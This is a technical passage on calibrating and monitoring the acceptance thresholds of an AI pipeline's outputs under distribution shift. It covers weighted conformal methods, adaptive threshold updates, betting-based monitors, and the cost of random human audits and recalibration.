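Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the 200 accepted cases count as about 135. If 90% of queries were now hard, the same 200 cases would count as 31, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on the 20 hard ones.

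The exact binomial test doesn't work with weighted cases. The company can instead randomly keep each calibration case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. Here, it would keep all the hard cases and a quarter of the easy ones, leaving about 65 accepted cases with 7 wrong. These are a random sample from the new mix, so the exact test applies, but the company would discard two-thirds of its accepted cases.

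*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives two requirements for reweighting. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must stay the same, and the company must know the weights or estimate them very accurately. After a change in refund policy, reweighted labels would still reflect the old policy. If customers start writing in a language that was missing from the calibration data, the company has no cases in that language to reweight.

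One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, which needs no labels. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability c of being new, that input's weight is c/(1 − c), so a c of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights recover the true loss on the new data. Their implementation worked on shifts they constructed but failed on real changes of task. They attribute the failure to the simple word counts their classifier used.

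Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, extend their method for screening batches in the same way. Their motivating problem is that chemists choose which molecules to test, so the tested ones aren't representative of the rest of the library. For a pipeline that accepts or escalates outputs, the weighted p-value of a new output is

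p = (w(new) + total weight of wrong calibration outputs with at least this confidence) / (w(new) + total weight of all calibration outputs)

In the example, a hard query with a confidence of 0.90 had a p-value of 11/501, or 2.2%, before the shift. With the weights, the p-value rises to (2.5 + 17.5)/502.5, or 4.0%. The batch procedure described earlier relies on a kind of positive dependence between p-values that the weights can destroy. Jin and Candès therefore use a modified procedure, which calculates a separate cut-off for each new case and still limits the false discovery rate.

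Other methods don't need the true ratio and instead give more weight to calibration cases that probably resemble the current ones, such as recent cases. *Non-exchangeable conformal risk control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to average losses. The average loss can then exceed the target by an amount that depends on how much the weighted cases differ from the new ones. The company usually can't measure that difference. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes that the weights in this approach must not depend on the data. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the effective sample size is only about 200, even with an unlimited history. Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction instead weights calibration cases by their similarity to the new input. Saeed and colleagues say it gives only a partial guarantee on risk.

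No weighting can remove the abstention floor, which rises with the base error rate on the new data.

### Separate thresholds for known groups

If the company calibrates a separate threshold for each group, it doesn't need to know the new mix, because when every group meets the target, any mix of them does too.

Suppose the company tests easy and hard queries separately, each with half of δ. At a threshold of 0.90, the easy group passes with 4 errors in 180. The hard group has only 20 accepted cases, and a test at the 5% level needs at least 29 even if none are wrong. The company therefore escalates all hard queries until it has more labels. If half of all queries are hard, this gives 22.5% coverage and an error rate of about 2%, while a single threshold of 0.90 for all queries would give 32.5% coverage but an error rate of 10.8%.

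This protects against a change in the mix of groups but not against a change within a group, such as harder questions about cards. The company must also be able to identify each query's group by the same rule in calibration and in use. Queries that fit no known group need a fallback, such as escalation. Saeed and colleagues tried to assign inputs to groups automatically by measuring how far they had drifted from known data, but this made little difference.

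### Moving the threshold after each label

*Adaptive conformal inference*, the method of Gibbs and Candès, requires no knowledge of the shift, but it needs a label soon after each prediction. They designed it for prediction sets. Instead of always using the target α, the method uses a working error level αₜ and changes it after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger.

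For any sequence of cases whatsoever, the average error over T cases differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a 10% target, a starting level of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, this bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger step adapts faster but makes the level fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, sets built with a fixed level missed the true value far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets missed it about as often as intended.

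The equivalent update for a confidence threshold λ is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(errₜ − α)

where errₜ is 1 if the pipeline accepts a wrong output. With the same settings, an accepted error raises the threshold by 0.0045 and any other result lowers it by 0.0005, so nine other results cancel out one error. The bound covers a long-run average, so the pipeline could have twice the permitted errors one month and none the next. It also covers accepted errors per query, not the accepted error rate.

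To control the accepted error rate, the company can update the threshold only after accepted outputs. If the threshold starts at 0.85 and the step is 0.005, the number of accepted errors can exceed 10% of the number of accepted outputs by at most 31, however the data shift. After about 31 excess errors, the threshold passes 1 and the pipeline accepts nothing until someone recalibrates it.

### A reversed sign in the main test

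Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference on the three kinds of shift described earlier. When the data were split in order, it cut the share of configurations that missed the target from 60% to 4%. When high-error outputs became more common, it kept misses below 12%. But when the threshold was used on a different dataset, the method missed the target as often as a fixed threshold did, and none of the seven step sizes tried helped.

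These results are hard to interpret because Kotte's update has the wrong sign in both the equation and the pseudocode. The pipeline accepts outputs that score at least λ, but the printed rule adds γ(α − errₜ) to λ, so an accepted error lowers the threshold and lets more outputs through.

The results suggest that the code had the same mistake. In one test, a model moved from news articles to social media and accepted 99% of about 1,300 outputs, with an average loss of 53%. With the step size used, the correct rule would have kept the accepted loss per query to about 18%, unless nearly all the outputs tied for the top score. Larger steps also reduced average abstention from 59% to 26%, but the correct rule should abstain sooner with larger steps on such difficult data.

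A reversed rule could also produce the fall from 60% to 4%. If accepted errors start below the target, the rule keeps raising the threshold until the pipeline accepts nothing and so can't miss its target. The apparent success under gradual drift therefore needs a new test with the sign corrected. The failure across datasets would probably remain, because the base error rates there were at least 40% and the rule limits only errors per query.

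### Releasing outputs after the evidence builds up

An *anytime-valid* monitor keeps its guarantee however often someone checks it. The monitors in recent papers mostly use the betting test described earlier, in which a gambler bets on each output being right. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, run a separate bet for each candidate threshold. After case i, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

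1 + stake × (α − errorᵢ)

The gambler chooses each stake before seeing the label, and a threshold passes once the gambler's wealth for that threshold reaches 1/δ. Xu and colleagues assume that cases are drawn independently from one source, and they limit the average loss over all cases, such as accepted errors per query.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) adapts the idea to the accepted error rate. At each threshold, the gambler bets only on outputs that the threshold would accept. The pipeline releases nothing until the wealth at some threshold passes the required level, and then uses the most permissive threshold that has passed it. With five candidates and δ at 10%, a Bonferroni correction sets that level at 50 units. For a 10% target and a stake of one half, 81 correct outputs in a row are enough to pass it.

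The error rate among released outputs never exceeded the target in 480 test streams built from eight benchmarks. At the targets Khosravi and Huo highlight, the method released between 29% and 72% of outputs. They also tested 16 settings with case orders chosen to be difficult for the method. The error rate stayed within the target in all 160 streams, but the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. These tests therefore contradict the paper's claim that the method both meets the target and releases outputs in every setting.

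Past evidence doesn't prove that a threshold is still safe. Wealth earned in good months remains after the model gets worse, and the basic version of the method never withdraws a certificate. Its proof assumes that a threshold stays safe once it becomes safe. A second version restarts all the bets on a schedule, and after each restart the pipeline needs about 100 to 400 cases before it can release outputs again. Khosravi and Huo also tested the basic method on models that were being retrained between rounds and found no violations in 100 runs. But the runs replayed the recorded cases in shuffled order, which would remove much of any drift that the retraining caused.

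Kotte's monitor can withdraw a certificate. For each threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the average error of all past cases at or above that threshold, and it accepts outputs only at thresholds where the bound is within the target. On the 16 moves between datasets, it had no violations because it accepted nothing. It accepted outputs where the target was achievable, including 65% in one data-extraction test with a 10% target and 97% in a test on news articles with a 40% target.

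In their basic form, all these monitors need *full feedback*, a label for every case, including those the pipeline refuses. If people supply the labels, the automatic verdicts save no work. Full feedback makes sense when an automatic check can supply the labels, as in Khosravi and Huo's tests, or when the right answer becomes known later anyway.

### What no monitor can guarantee

Kotte also presents an impossibility result. If the pipeline gets labels only for outputs it accepts, and the shift can be of any kind, then no procedure that ever accepts an output can guarantee that the error rate among accepted outputs always stays within the target.

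In the proof, an adversary controls the data, and the pipeline must decide whether to accept each output before its label is available. The adversary makes the first accepted output wrong, so the error rate among accepted outputs at that point is 100%. The chance of a violation therefore equals the chance that the pipeline ever accepts an output, and the only safe procedure is to refuse every case.

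The same argument applies with full feedback, although Kotte concludes that full feedback avoids the problem. Labels for all earlier cases don't reveal whether the next output is wrong, so the adversary can still make the first accepted output wrong. The argument doesn't rule out Kotte's monitor, which guarantees a limit on the average chance of error over all past cases above a threshold, including cases it refused. It also doesn't rule out guarantees that allow a limited excess of errors, such as the 31 extra errors in the earlier example.

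When a pipeline collects labels only for accepted outputs, its operators can't tell whether outputs below the threshold have become safe unless the pipeline accepts some of them. Khosravi and Huo note that their method remains valid in this case but can never move to a more permissive threshold.

The support company, by contrast, lacks labels for accepted outputs, which it can get by auditing a random sample. Its staff handle every escalated query, so comparing the model's verdict with theirs takes little extra work.

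### What a random audit costs

Suppose the pipeline accepts 1,000 outputs a day and staff check a random 2% of them. At three minutes each, the 20 checks take an hour.

To raise an alarm, the company can reverse the bet so that the gambler bets on errors. Kotte proves that this type of test is valid even when only accepted outputs are labeled. If the target is 10% and the company wants to detect a doubling to 20%, the best stake doubles the gambler's money after each error and multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, after each correct output. As long as the error rate is 10% or less, the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%, so the company can raise the alarm when the gambler reaches ten units.

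The table gives approximate average times to detect a doubling of the error rate, assuming the rate was at the target before it doubled and the bet starts when it doubles.

| Target | Rate after doubling | Audited outputs before the alarm | Days | Wrong outputs accepted by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 60 | 3 | 600 |
| 5% | 10% | 125 | 6 | 625 |
| 1% | 2% | 660 | 33 | 660 |

The number of wrong outputs that get through before the alarm depends on the share of outputs the staff check. It hardly depends on the target, because the staff find about a dozen errors before the alarm in each case. If they audited 10% of outputs instead of 2%, about 125 wrong outputs would get through, but the audit would take five hours a day.

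Detection times vary widely. With a 5% target, the alarm takes more than 250 audits to go off roughly one time in ten. Small increases take many more audits to detect. A rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 2,300 on average, even with the best stake.

A long good period also delays the alarm. If the target is 5% and only 3% of outputs are wrong, the gambler will typically have less than a millionth of a unit left after 500 audits. If the error rate then rose to 10%, the gambler would need more than 700 further audits just to win back the losses. The company can avoid this by starting a new bet each month, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm per month. It can also reset the wealth to one unit whenever it falls lower, which works like a classic alarm called CUSUM. This needs a higher alarm level because each reset creates another opportunity for a false alarm. Saeed and colleagues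 set their CUSUM alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams with no shift would trigger it.

The audited outputs must be a random sample. Customer complaints can't replace it, because customers miss some errors and don't report all the ones they notice. The company can check some outputs more often than others, such as those just above the threshold, if it corrects for the different rates. Xu and colleagues do this by dividing each audited error by the probability that the case would be audited. An error found among outputs checked at a 2% rate therefore counts as 50 errors, to account for the outputs nobody checked. Such large values force the gambler to make small bets. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, concentrating labels on the most informative cases gave better thresholds for the same number of labels.

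A random audit can also supply the labels for a release monitor. According to Khosravi and Huo, checking a random share π of all cases multiplies the bound on the time to a certificate by 1/π, so checking 2% of cases could take up to 50 times as many cases as checking every one.

### When to recalibrate

The company should recalibrate after any alarm, as well as before planned changes. After an alarm, it should first stop accepting outputs, or at least raise the threshold. At 20 audits a day, the company would need more than six days to collect 128 labelled outputs, enough to certify a 10% target with up to eight errors. If it sends every query to its staff instead, the 1,000 outputs a day that it used to accept all get labels, so it has enough in a few hours. It should use only labels from after the alarm, since older ones may describe the system as it was before the change.

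Frequent recalibration adds risk because each new calibration set could be unlucky. If the company recalibrates every month with a δ of 10% and new labels each time, the chance of getting at least one bad threshold in a year can be as high as 72%. To keep the chance for the whole year to 10%, it can divide δ by 12. If it doesn't know how often it will recalibrate, it can give each successive period a smaller share of δ. Khosravi and Huo's schedule gives about 61% of δ to the first period, 15% to the second and 7% to the third, and the shares never add up to more than δ.

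If nothing has changed, the company can keep adding labels to one growing calibration set. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, show that a margin designed for a single calibration isn't enough if the company keeps recalculating the threshold, because under mild conditions the error rate will repeatedly exceed the target. Their larger margin keeps every threshold valid at once with probability 1 − δ. It applies to losses that can only fall as the threshold rises, such as accepted errors per query. For a 10% target and a δ of 10%, their formula gives a margin of 4.6 percentage points with 500 cases and 1.2 points with 10,000. With 500 cases, the company could allow 26 accepted errors, compared with 49 under conformal risk control. The method can also handle a shift, but only if the weights are known.

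Recalibrating on a fixed schedule is useful even without an alarm, because an audit is slow to detect small changes. At 20 checks a day, an audit would take almost four months on average to detect the rise from 5% to 6%. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 cases for streams that change moderately, and every 200 to 500 if the model is updated often. Restarting that often makes sense when an automatic check labels every case. With 20 human labels a day, 1,000 labels take 50 days, so a company that relies on them might recalibrate every two or three months.
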